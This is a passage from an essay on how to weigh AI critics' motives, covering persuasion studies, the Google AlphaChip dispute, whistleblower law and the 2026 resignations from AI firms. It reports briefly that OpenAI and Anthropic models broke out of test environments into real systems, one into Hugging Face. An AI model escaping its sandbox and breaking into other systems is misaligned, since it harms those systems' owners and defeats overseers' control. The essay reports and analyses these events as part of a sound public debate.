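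A critic's motives matter most in determining what they look for. titotal wanted to show that the forecast was too confident about an early date, and correcting the errors that titotal and Johnson found moved the date later. In November 2026 the forecasters discovered that their newer model had predicted too slow a pace of progress. A critic who thought the original dates were too late might have looked for signs of this, but titotal had little reason to.

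## Does it matter whom the critic attacks and what the critic stands to gain?

Guessing at a critic's motives usually counts against the critic, as when Mowshowitz remarked on how many sceptical posts titotal had written. But it can also help the critic, because listeners tend to find people convincing when they would lose money, position or friends if others believed their claim.

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*, on the psychology of persuasion, attributes this to trust, because people seem more honest when they have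 nothing to gain.

A 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two reasons for distrust. As Wood (1978) describes it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he had been linked to industry or to environmental interests, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

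When the lawyer spoke up for the river in front of environmentalists, participants suspected that he was saying what his audience wanted to hear, and they judged him insincere. When he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but that his past had given him a slanted view of the facts. In both cases he persuaded them less than when his past or his audience gave him reason to argue the other side.

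Listeners ask themselves why someone is making a claim. The speaker may be trying to please an audience, may be biased, or may be describing what is true. If bias or a wish to please would have led the speaker to say the opposite, the most likely reason for the claim seems to be that it is true.

The effect does not always appear. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker people knew nothing about. In a later experiment, reluctant and neutral witnesses were both more persuasive than biased ones, but did not differ significantly from each other. Arguing against interest may therefore do little more than remove the suspicion of bias. Wood also predicted that listeners would dismiss a position very far from their own as biased, whoever took it. If she was right, a reader who finds the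 idea of human extinction absurd will look for some other reason why an engineer resigned over it.

### What does a sacrifice prove?

Economists call an action a costly signal when people find it convincing because it would be too difficult or expensive for a pretender. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided that less able people find studying harder. Resigning from an AI company works in a similar way, because someone who is only pretending to be worried would rather keep the salary.

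Giving up something valuable to issue a warning shows only that the critic is sincere. Suppose that 1,000 people issue warnings. Of these, 300 do not believe what they say and are wrong, 600 are sincere but wrong, and 100 are sincere and right, so the base rate is 10%. Suppose also that one in ten sincere critics gives up something valuable and that no insincere critic does. Then 60 wrong critics and 10 right ones make a sacrifice, so a critic who does so has about a 14% chance of being right, four percentage points above the base rate, even though the sacrifice rules out every insincere critic.

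If sincere critics are equally likely to make a sacrifice whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio of a sacrifice is 1 divided by the share of wrong critics who are sincere. That share is two-thirds here, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If 800 of the 900 wrong critics had been insincere, the ratio would have been 9, and a critic who made the sacrifice would have had a 50% chance of being right. So a sacrifice is the strongest evidence of accuracy in disputes with many paid advocates, and very weak evidence when almost everyone is sincere.

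Critics can also gain from a sacrifice. An engineer who resigns may lose a salary but gain admirers, and will find it harder to admit a mistake afterwards. Much depends on whether the people the critic cares about agree with the criticism. If all your friends dislike a company, attacking it won't hurt your standing with them, though defending it might.

### Did OpenAI get too much criticism?

Andrew Critch did defend such a company. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a LessWrong post, he wrote that he was on balance a fan of OpenAI and that people were vilifying it too much. He had spent about twelve years trying to reduce the risk of human extinction, including a period at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. He defended OpenAI even though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years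 at about 20% and had signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

Critch argued that OpenAI attracted more criticism than other companies because it had shown more, releasing products that anyone could test and publishing its plans. He feared that joining in the criticism would teach companies to keep quiet, and that the public would then understand the risks less well. But he wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models, because he thought it had released them recklessly.

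Invented numbers can illustrate the effect he described. Suppose one company has ten serious faults and outsiders can see 80% of them, while another has twenty and outsiders can see 20%. Critics will find eight faults at the first company and four at the second, so anyone who judges by the number of criticisms will think the worse company is better. The eight criticisms can all be correct, but the number of complaints about a company depends on its openness as well as its conduct.

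Two of the longer replies disputed Critch's reasoning without questioning his motives. One commenter agreed that people might be vilifying OpenAI disproportionately, but found it odd to criticize Microsoft so harshly and OpenAI so gently, since Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had made it a partner.

Another commenter questioned whether OpenAI deserved thanks for alerting the public to a danger it may have brought closer. If AI progress depends mainly on cheaper computing power, OpenAI only showed people earlier what was coming anyway. The commenter thought it was closer to the truth that progress depends mainly on new ideas, in which case OpenAI brought the danger forward by betting on larger language models. The commenter guessed that this had used up three to seven years that researchers could have spent on safety, but still rated OpenAI better than about 90% of the companies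 that might have taken its place, and gave it credit for its charter and its published thinking on risk.

### What happened when the target was Anthropic?

In 2025 a LessWrong post made much the same accusation against the researchers who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. It argued that they had sped up AI twice, first by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by starting a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities. It also claimed that none of their safety work could make up for this. A moderator called the post an edge case under the site's rules, and leaned towards allowing it partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a public figure.

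Several of the replies came from people with something at stake. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, wrote that he had upvoted the post and that it was fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he feared. He said that not knowing whether such investments do good or harm "sucks". But he thought Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him, and he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety work. Conceding the criticism went somewhat against his own interest, which makes his defence easier to believe, though it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without his money.

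An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong, and that he would have quit and spoken out if he agreed with it. He did not have time to go through the errors. He had written down in advance what would make him leave, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's published safety policy, and had resolved not to count his pay as a reason to stay.

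Outsiders can learn something from such a promise only if they know what would trigger it. Another member pointed out that Anthropic had since rewritten the policy and asked what would count as a violation if the rewrite did not. Without an answer, readers cannot tell whether he stayed because the company had behaved well or because his conditions for leaving were hard to meet.

Other members criticised the argument itself. One said that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, people who worry less will build it, and that this matters more than a small delay. Another said that the word "accelerationists" in the title suggested people who want society to collapse.

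Forum members accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of hastening a dangerous technology, and both companies had defenders who said that others would have built it soon anyway. In 2023 one of Critch's critics estimated that Google was only about six months behind OpenAI. The two threads differ in author, year and tone as well as target, so they can't show whether LessWrong is kinder to Anthropic.

### Do insiders know best?

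In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. US Senator Bernie Sanders said on the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this.

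The science writer Philip Ball accepts that both men were acting in good faith in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). But he argues that their jobs have not made them good judges of the question. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball replied that he could have made up that story himself without any inside knowledge. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from.

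Ball treats Coxon much as participants in the 1978 experiment treated the lawyer with an environmental past, as sincere but biased. Whether that is fair depends on the claim. Even after a short stay, Coxon is a good source on whether his colleagues are afraid of AI. The probability that they are right to be afraid depends on how future systems will behave and how governments will respond, and he could not have learned either by working with them.

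Ball also says that Hubinger's figure seems plucked out of thin air and that this is "not how probabilities work". That goes too far, because people routinely use a probability to state how strongly they believe in an event that has never happened, and doing so can be sensible. But the number is only as good as the reasons behind it, and Ball is right that interviewers should have asked for them.

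His claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable has better support than it might seem, because people's opinions affect where they work. Someone who thinks AI is just a useful tool is less likely to join a company founded out of fear of it, so agreement among that company's researchers is weak evidence, as with the disciples of Goldman's guru. Employees with shares also have a reason to play down dangers that might lead to regulation. Insiders could therefore overestimate AI's power because of this selection and underestimate its risks because of their pay.

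The summary under the headline of Ball's September article also says that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong. That claim is too broad for the speed of progress, which *AI 2027* predicted fairly well. But predicting capabilities well does not show that the same people are right about extinction, which is a different kind of forecast.

### Are warnings a form of marketing?

Others doubt the motives behind the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. Ball suggests, more mildly, that alarm may help sell AI, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful.

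The 1966 experiment was simple because everyone knew what the criminal wanted, but people disagree about which statements are against an AI company's interest. A warning might frighten customers and invite regulation, or it might impress investors and burden smaller rivals. Sincere and cynical companies could therefore issue the same warning, so the warning is poor evidence of whether a company is sincere.

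California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, weakens Sacks's charge but doesn't disprove it. The law puts its heaviest duties on AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That group included Anthropic but almost no start-ups, so the law is a poor tool for crushing small competitors. One critic in the 2025 LessWrong thread made the opposite complaint, that Amodei wanted rules too light to make any model safer. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that it finds easier to follow than its large rivals do.

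There is also little evidence that warning about AI's dangers helps companies sell it, and Swoboda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about investment in AI. A business choosing accounting software has little reason to prefer a product whose maker says it may escape human control.

The accusation of marketing fits a company or a chief executive with shares much better than it fits Coxon, who forfeited his equity when he left. Someone trying to profit by raising Anthropic's value would have kept the shares. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so the case for his sincerity rests on other evidence. Neither fact is evidence about how likely extinction is.

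Critics who give up money can still face a related charge, "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term in 2021 for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's claim that its product will transform society, but say the change will be for the worse. Even when the critic is sincere and has sacrificed a lot, the company gets free publicity for its claims.

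But criticism is criti-hype only if the boasts it repeats are false. If a model really can break into another company's computers, saying so is accurate reporting. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and left the model a route to the internet. She is right that the humans were careless, which is a good reason not to describe the model as a rogue killer. The break-in still shows what a model can do when its operators make a mistake, which safety researchers would want to know.

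### Do journalists write off people who call AI overrated?

Critics who think AI is overrated complain that they get the opposite treatment. In December 2024 Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, divided people into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and sucks". He put himself in the first group and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, in the second. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* replied that this misrepresented many sceptics, since a technology can be dangerous because it works badly.

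The newsletter also argues that technology journalists in general depend too heavily on the companies they cover. It says many reporters repeated Uber's description of itself in the 2010s, which helped the company avoid scrutiny while it weakened taxi rules and workers' rights. Newton himself had said he deeply regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, which sceptics had been right about. The newsletter also accuses him of citing stories about AI's achievements that did not show what he said they did.

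That last accusation is the most useful one, because a reader can check it against the stories. The cryptocurrency argument is weaker. Being right about one technology is some evidence of good judgement, but people who are sceptical of every new technology will be right whenever one fails, so a reader also needs to know how often the critic was sceptical of technologies that succeeded.

*Disconnect* also saw little reason to expect generative AI to keep improving exponentially, and called human-level AI little more than a science-fiction dream. METR's measurements since then are strong evidence against its doubts about progress. But they have no bearing on whether reporters are too close to technology companies, and a journalist who dismissed the newsletter because of its forecast would miss a criticism of journalism that may well be correct.

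According to *Disconnect*, some sceptics have also suffered severe career consequences for resisting their colleagues' enthusiasm. If Coxon's resignation proved that AI is close to having dangerous powers, a sceptic's lost job would prove that it is nowhere near having them. These conclusions cannot both be true, so a critic's sacrifice does not prove the critic right, even if the critic is sincere.

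## How do AI companies answer critics of their own work?

AI companies are seldom neutral judges of their critics, because the critics have attacked something the companies built or sell. The companies also tend to hold the data needed to settle the disagreement. Google's dispute over a chip-design paper is unusually well documented, because it has lasted more than five years and a lawsuit made much of the internal argument public.

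### What did Google claim about chip design?

Chip designers have to fit large blocks, mostly memory, and up to millions of tiny logic components onto a small rectangle. Placing connected parts far apart requires long wires, which slow the chip down and waste power, but packing everything tightly leaves too little room for the wires.

To compare layouts, a program quickly estimates their wire length. For each connection, it finds the smallest rectangle around all the points to be joined and adds the rectangle's width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

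An old method called simulated annealing starts with any layout and tries small changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps changes that improve the score and, especially early on, some that worsen it, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout. Google's researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network places the blocks one at a time and then receives a score for wire length and crowding. The researchers could also train it first on other chips, which they called pre-training.

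In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that their method, which Google now calls AlphaChip, produced chip layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts on all the main measures. They tested it on five sections of Google's own AI chips. They also reported that it beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic program.

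### What happened to the critic inside Google?

Satrajit Chatterjee, who had a doctorate in chip-design software, managed a Google team that was evaluating whether the method could become a product. He gave his account under oath in his lawsuit against the company (Chatterjee, 2023, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*).

He alleges that in 2020 his team found that commercial programs were competitive with Google's method and that simulated annealing beat it. He also says the earlier comparisons were unfair because the researchers had customised their own method for each section of a chip but left the commercial programs on default settings, and because more than a third of the runs with a program from the software company Cadence had failed. Google was then discussing a $120 million cloud-computing deal with another maker of chip-design software, which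 wanted to know how its own program had done.

In November 2020 Chatterjee sent senior staff a memo complaining that the project's leaders dismissed concerns partly by "turning the team member into an outsider". This is boundary work inside a single company. One manager accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs, while another saw "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling. A further study by his team found that the two methods scored similarly on most sections, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. He says a member of the original project reproduced these results.

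*Nature* published the paper three months later. Chatterjee alleges that Google did not tell the journal's reviewers about his team's findings and skipped its usual internal review. In 2022 Google refused to let him and his co-authors publish a critical paper, *Stronger Baselines*, and fired him the same year, after he said he would take his concerns to the chief executive and the board. Google told *The New York Times* that it had dismissed him "with cause".

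He sued in May 2022, and the case moved forward in August 2023. His claim depends on why Google fired him and whether he reasonably suspected that it was breaking the law. A verdict would not show which method places blocks better.

### Could outsiders repeat the result?

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote an admiring commentary that compared its results to magic. He then tried to replicate the results with Chung-Kuan Cheng and others. Google had released only some of the code and almost none of the data, so the team had to reverse-engineer parts of the method.

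Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found that human experts and simulated annealing beat Google's method in most of their tests. DatacenterDynamics reported that Kahng later withdrew his published commentary praising Google's work. The withdrawal is some evidence of sincerity, but his group had also developed RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten.

Communications of the ACM (2023), a computing magazine, reported that some other experts would not speak openly because Google is such an important source of research funding. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, did speak, although he said he did not want "a fight with Google".

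In *The False Dawn* (2023), chip-design specialist Igor Markov then compared *Stronger Baselines* with the UCSD results and Google's own publications. He concluded that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting had substantially undermined the integrity of Google's *Nature* paper.

In September 2023 *Nature* announced in an editor's note that it was investigating the AlphaChip paper. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum in which Google's researchers clarified their methods. By then Google had also released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) was Google's fullest reply. It attacked both the critics and their evidence, and quoted a private message in which a *Nature* editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

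### Which points could a third party check?

The first table lists the points about evidence, and the second lists those about people.

| Point about evidence | Raised by | What later work showed | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 replication did no pre-training | Goldie and colleagues | True. UCSD has since used Google's pre-trained model | Yes, since 2024 |
| It used too little computing power | Goldie and colleagues | True. UCSD has since used about ten times as many data-collecting processes, still half of Google's number | Yes |
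| It stopped training too early | Goldie and colleagues | UCSD has since doubled the length of training | Yes |
| Its test chips used old technology | Goldie and colleagues | UCSD has since added newer designs, including Google's one public example | Yes |
| Google compared its method with weak versions of its rivals | Markov | UCSD's improved annealing usually wins | Yes, on public designs |
| Google did not disclose that it used starting positions from commercial software | Markov | Google confirmed using them but said they made no difference. UCSD's latest test found little effect | Yes, on public designs |
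| Google has not released its training chips | Markov | Still true | Only Google can fix this |

| Point about people | Raised by | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had peer-reviewed the 2023 replication | Goldie and colleagues | True then, but a journal accepted the updated study in December 2025 |
| Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines* without saying so | Goldie and colleagues | They say he admitted it on LinkedIn and later deleted the post |
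| Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and did not disclose it | Goldie and colleagues | The April 2024 version of his analysis names Synopsys as his employer |
| Chatterjee admitted having no evidence of fraud | Goldie and colleagues | They quote a Google investigator's sworn statement |
| Google had a large contract at stake | Chatterjee | His complaint quotes internal emails |

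Google was right that UCSD's 2023 study had not tested the method as the *Nature* paper described it. But UCSD had an excuse, because Google had not released the chip designs it had trained the method on, and had written in its own instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

Of the points about people, Markov's undisclosed co-authorship of *Stronger Baselines* matters most. He argued that agreement between separate groups made the criticism more trustworthy, but he was a member of one of those groups. The paper and his analysis are therefore closely linked sources, like Goldman's guru and his disciples. The UCSD results are better evidence because Kahng's team ran its own experiments, though Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s, which Markov disclosed.

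The point about Chatterjee's admission is much weaker than it sounds, because fraud requires intent, and someone can have good evidence that a result is wrong without any evidence that anybody lied. Google could still fairly object to Markov's harsher accusations. For example, he suggested that the training chips might have been too similar to the test chips, but he had no access to either.

### Where does the chip dispute stand in 2026?

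Cheng and Kahng's team answered Google's technical objections by rerunning the tests. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, they tested the pre-trained model on Google's only public example, a processor with 133 large blocks, and on versions two and four times as large. The table gives the score that both methods tried to minimise, so lower is better.

| Blocks | Google's method, no pre-training | Google's method, pre-trained | Simulated annealing |
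|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.772 (38 hours) | 0.761 (55 hours) | 0.750 (11 hours) |
| 266 | 0.876 (39 hours) | 0.735 (86 hours) | 0.729 (7 hours) |
| 532 | failed | 0.707 (189 hours) | 0.693 (10 hours) |

Pre-training clearly helped, as Google had said it would, although on the middle design the pre-trained model also had twice as many rounds of training. Annealing still did better each time, by about 1% to 2%, with far less computing.

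The results on three other designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, were more mixed. Annealing had the best score in six of the nine cases, and versions of Google's method did in the other three. The pre-trained version beat annealing in all three cases on the largest design, and its layouts missed their timing targets by less than annealing's did in most of the nine cases. But a commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine. On one design, Google's method used about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and Cadence's program used fewer than three.

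Google had objected that it was unfair to compare its method with a commercial program newer than its paper, so the UCSD team also ran versions from 2019 and 2020 on one design and got similar results. As of November 2025, the team knew of no published, successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat the task as a reinforcement learning problem but describes its learning as inefficient.

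Google has other evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it. Goldie and colleagues report a 2020 blind test on 20 sections of Google's chips, in which their method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They say the software licences prohibit them from publishing such comparisons in full. Chatterjee's claim that Google ran the commercial programs badly is equally hard for outsiders to check.

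Google also used 10, 15 and then 25 of the method's layouts in successive generations of its AI chips. This is good evidence that the method is useful, because a company spending billions on chips would be unlikely to accept bad layouts to defend a paper. But it doesn't show that well-run annealing or a commercial program would have done worse.

*Updates Spark Uproar*, a 2024 follow-up in Communications of the ACM, reported that Google and its DeepMind division did not provide benchmark results when asked. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said the community could not verify Google's claims but could not call them wrong either. That is still fair for Google's own chips, but on public designs, the evidence is against the claim that the method beats the best alternatives. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive, an AI chip-design company, so they now have a commercial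 interest in the question too.

### How do companies treat staff who criticise them and leave?

Timnit Gebru's job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team ended in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had co-written about the costs and biases of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

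Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research and was an author of the chip paper, told staff that Gebru's paper had not met the company's bar for publication. He said it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Outsiders could judge that objection because the paper appeared at a conference in 2021. Dean and his co-authors used almost the same words about *Stronger Baselines*, which the public saw only through a leak. Companies can reasonably check what their staff publish, but those checks can hold back critical papers while letting favourable ones through. This happened at Google if Chatterjee is right that the chip paper skipped the usual review.

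In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI made departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. They could not reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI soon released former staff from the promise unless it bound both sides.

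Under those terms, former staff could praise OpenAI in public but not criticise it. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from their silence, since staff with serious complaints had the same reason to stay silent as staff with none.

OpenAI's response to David Robinson was milder, and it at least addressed his complaint rather than his motives. Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026, calling its culture "broken". According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

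Outsiders have little way to judge either statement, however, because a culture can be broken in many ways and OpenAI decides when slowing down is needed. They could much more easily judge a claim that a particular safety report left out a particular test result, but confidentiality rules are most likely to prevent that kind of claim.

### What legal protection do AI staff have?

Chatterjee sued under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which prohibits employers from punishing staff who tell a government agency, or a manager with authority over them, about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. The section does not cover dangers that break no law or regulation.

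California's SB 53 has filled part of that gap since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for making certain reports or use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

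Employees can make these reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. Companies above the law's revenue threshold must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, or a safety researcher who goes to a journalist. It would not have helped Chatterjee either, because overstating a chip-layout method does not put anyone in danger.

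The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Since 2 August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and a company cannot make them sign away their rights. It also protects people who go public in some cases, for example if they reported to the authorities and no appropriate action followed in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only reports of legal violations, so general worries about where AI is heading don't qualify.

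In the United States, federal securities rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who thinks a company is deceiving investors about what its AI can do could report it to the Commission, but the public might never see the report.

### Which criticism never reaches outsiders?

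Confidentiality tends to remove the details readers need to check a criticism. A former employee can usually call a company reckless without revealing a secret, but may not be able to say which test the company skipped. Outsiders then have only a vague accusation, so they judge the person who made it instead.

Pay probably affects which employees criticize their company, and when. AI companies often pay partly in shares that staff earn over several years, so an unhappy employee has a reason to wait. People with savings or another job lined up can afford to speak sooner. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic, but a colleague with the same worries and a family to support might not. Outsiders therefore hear from an unrepresentative group of critics and can't tell how many other employees share those views.

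Secrecy can also hurt a company that has a good answer to its critics. If Google's blind test was fair, it is strong evidence, but secrecy keeps outsiders from relying on it. Some of this secrecy has eased since Cadence and Synopsys changed their policies in 2022, which allowed the UCSD team to publish the scripts it used with their software.

Lawsuits can make public what companies and their staff would otherwise keep private. The public can read the chip project's internal emails because Chatterjee quoted them in his complaint, which Google asked the court to seal. Google has quoted sworn statements from the same case in its own defence.

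## Why does the press amplify some warnings and not others?

Confidentiality rules let former employees prove little in public, so journalists often have to decide how much attention a vague accusation deserves. Since 2023, at least four researchers have left AI companies and given broadly similar warnings, and the least senior of them reached by far the largest audience.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team studying how to control superhuman AI. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his resignation letter in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, then 27, left Anthropic on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and had done the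 same work at OpenAI.

| Who left | Position | Time served | What leaving cost | Main claim | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google | One of the field's most eminent scientists | Ten years | A job he left at 75, presumably after his shares had vested | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | A *New York Times* interview that news outlets repeated worldwide |
| Leike, OpenAI | Co-leader of a safety team | About three years | His job, though he joined Anthropic the same month | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
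| Sharma, Anthropic | Head of a safety team | Since 2023 | His job; he planned to study poetry | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Researcher | Four months, and about three years including OpenAI | All his Anthropic shares, though he kept his OpenAI ones | Both companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million views in five days |

The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), which asked what set Coxon apart. Coxon's count rose as reporters wrote. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), broadcast the day after he resigned, put it at more than 70 million. Four days later it was 169 million, according to the software blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That is about 28 times Leike's count. Huamani's Associated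 Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), reported the views as "more than 100 million people", which is too high because X can count the same person more than once.

Prestige cannot explain this ranking. Reviewers judged a paper much more favourably when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, but Coxon had no fame, team or prize. Hinton had already shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, when he left Google, and he won a Nobel prize in 2024.

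### Why did Coxon's warning spread so far?

Coxon's former colleagues backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, endorsed his account and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports.

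Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed Coxon before the announcement, told PBS that he could easily have imagined colleagues distancing themselves. Instead they supported Coxon, which gave reporters a second source and a second, more startling story. Leike did not get the same kind of support. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same week but did not publicly endorse Leike's complaint.

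Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares, leaving two months before any of them vested, Axios' *Scoop* reported. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. But his post already had over 115 million views when Axios published its story, so the lost shares cannot have caused the first surge.

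Ramkumar gave most weight to Coxon's decision to quit the industry altogether, which was public from the start. But Sharma had also left the industry entirely, to study poetry, and his letter drew about a hundredth as many views.

The newspaper exclusive helped Coxon's warning spread. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he spoke to the *Journal* before he posted anything, so a full news story appeared alongside his thread. Hinton had done much the same with *The New York Times*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* recounts that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the week that Sharma resigned, with an opinion article in the same newspaper about advertising in ChatGPT. But access to a leading newspaper did not make Hinton's or Hitzig's warning spread as Coxon's did.

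Events that summer better explain the attention. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development deliberately. Coxon told *WIRED* that his post broke through because of its timing, and pointed to the recent escapes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had dried out by the time Coxon posted.

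Lichtenberg also points to the public's growing hostility to data centres. Three sets of pollsters dated the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and in other polls at least 71% opposed having one nearby. People who already resent an industry may be more willing to believe the worst about it. But 77% in the Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices, and Coxon's thread does not mention data centres. A reader who has just learned that an AI hacked a company has a more direct reason to share a warning about AI escaping control.

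Wording may have mattered too. In a two-page letter with footnotes, Sharma worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, did not say specifically why he was leaving. Leike described a company with the wrong priorities. Coxon accused two named companies of gambling with the reader's life, in a post short enough to read in ten seconds.

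Four cases that differ in at least six ways are too few to separate these causes. The summer's incidents and the colleagues' support fit the cases best, since Sharma had neither, but an identical post by another researcher in the same week might have received little coverage.

### Whom do journalists ask about AI?

Journalists who cover AI already spend much of their time on the companies, which gives a resigning employee an advantage over other critics. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about a company's products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and roughly 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

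That was four years before ChatGPT, and the proportions may well have changed, but the finding suggests why a departure makes news. It happens on a particular day, involves a company readers have heard of, and contains a conflict. A professor who has held the same view for ten years offers none of these. Gizmodo remarked that Coxon's attitude and tone resembled those of journalist Robert Wright's new book on the same subject, which caused no comparable alarm.

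Reporters who rely on insiders also miss what those insiders overlook. People who think the technology is overrated are less likely to want to work at an AI company, so they seldom make news by resigning from one.

### What is an availability cascade?

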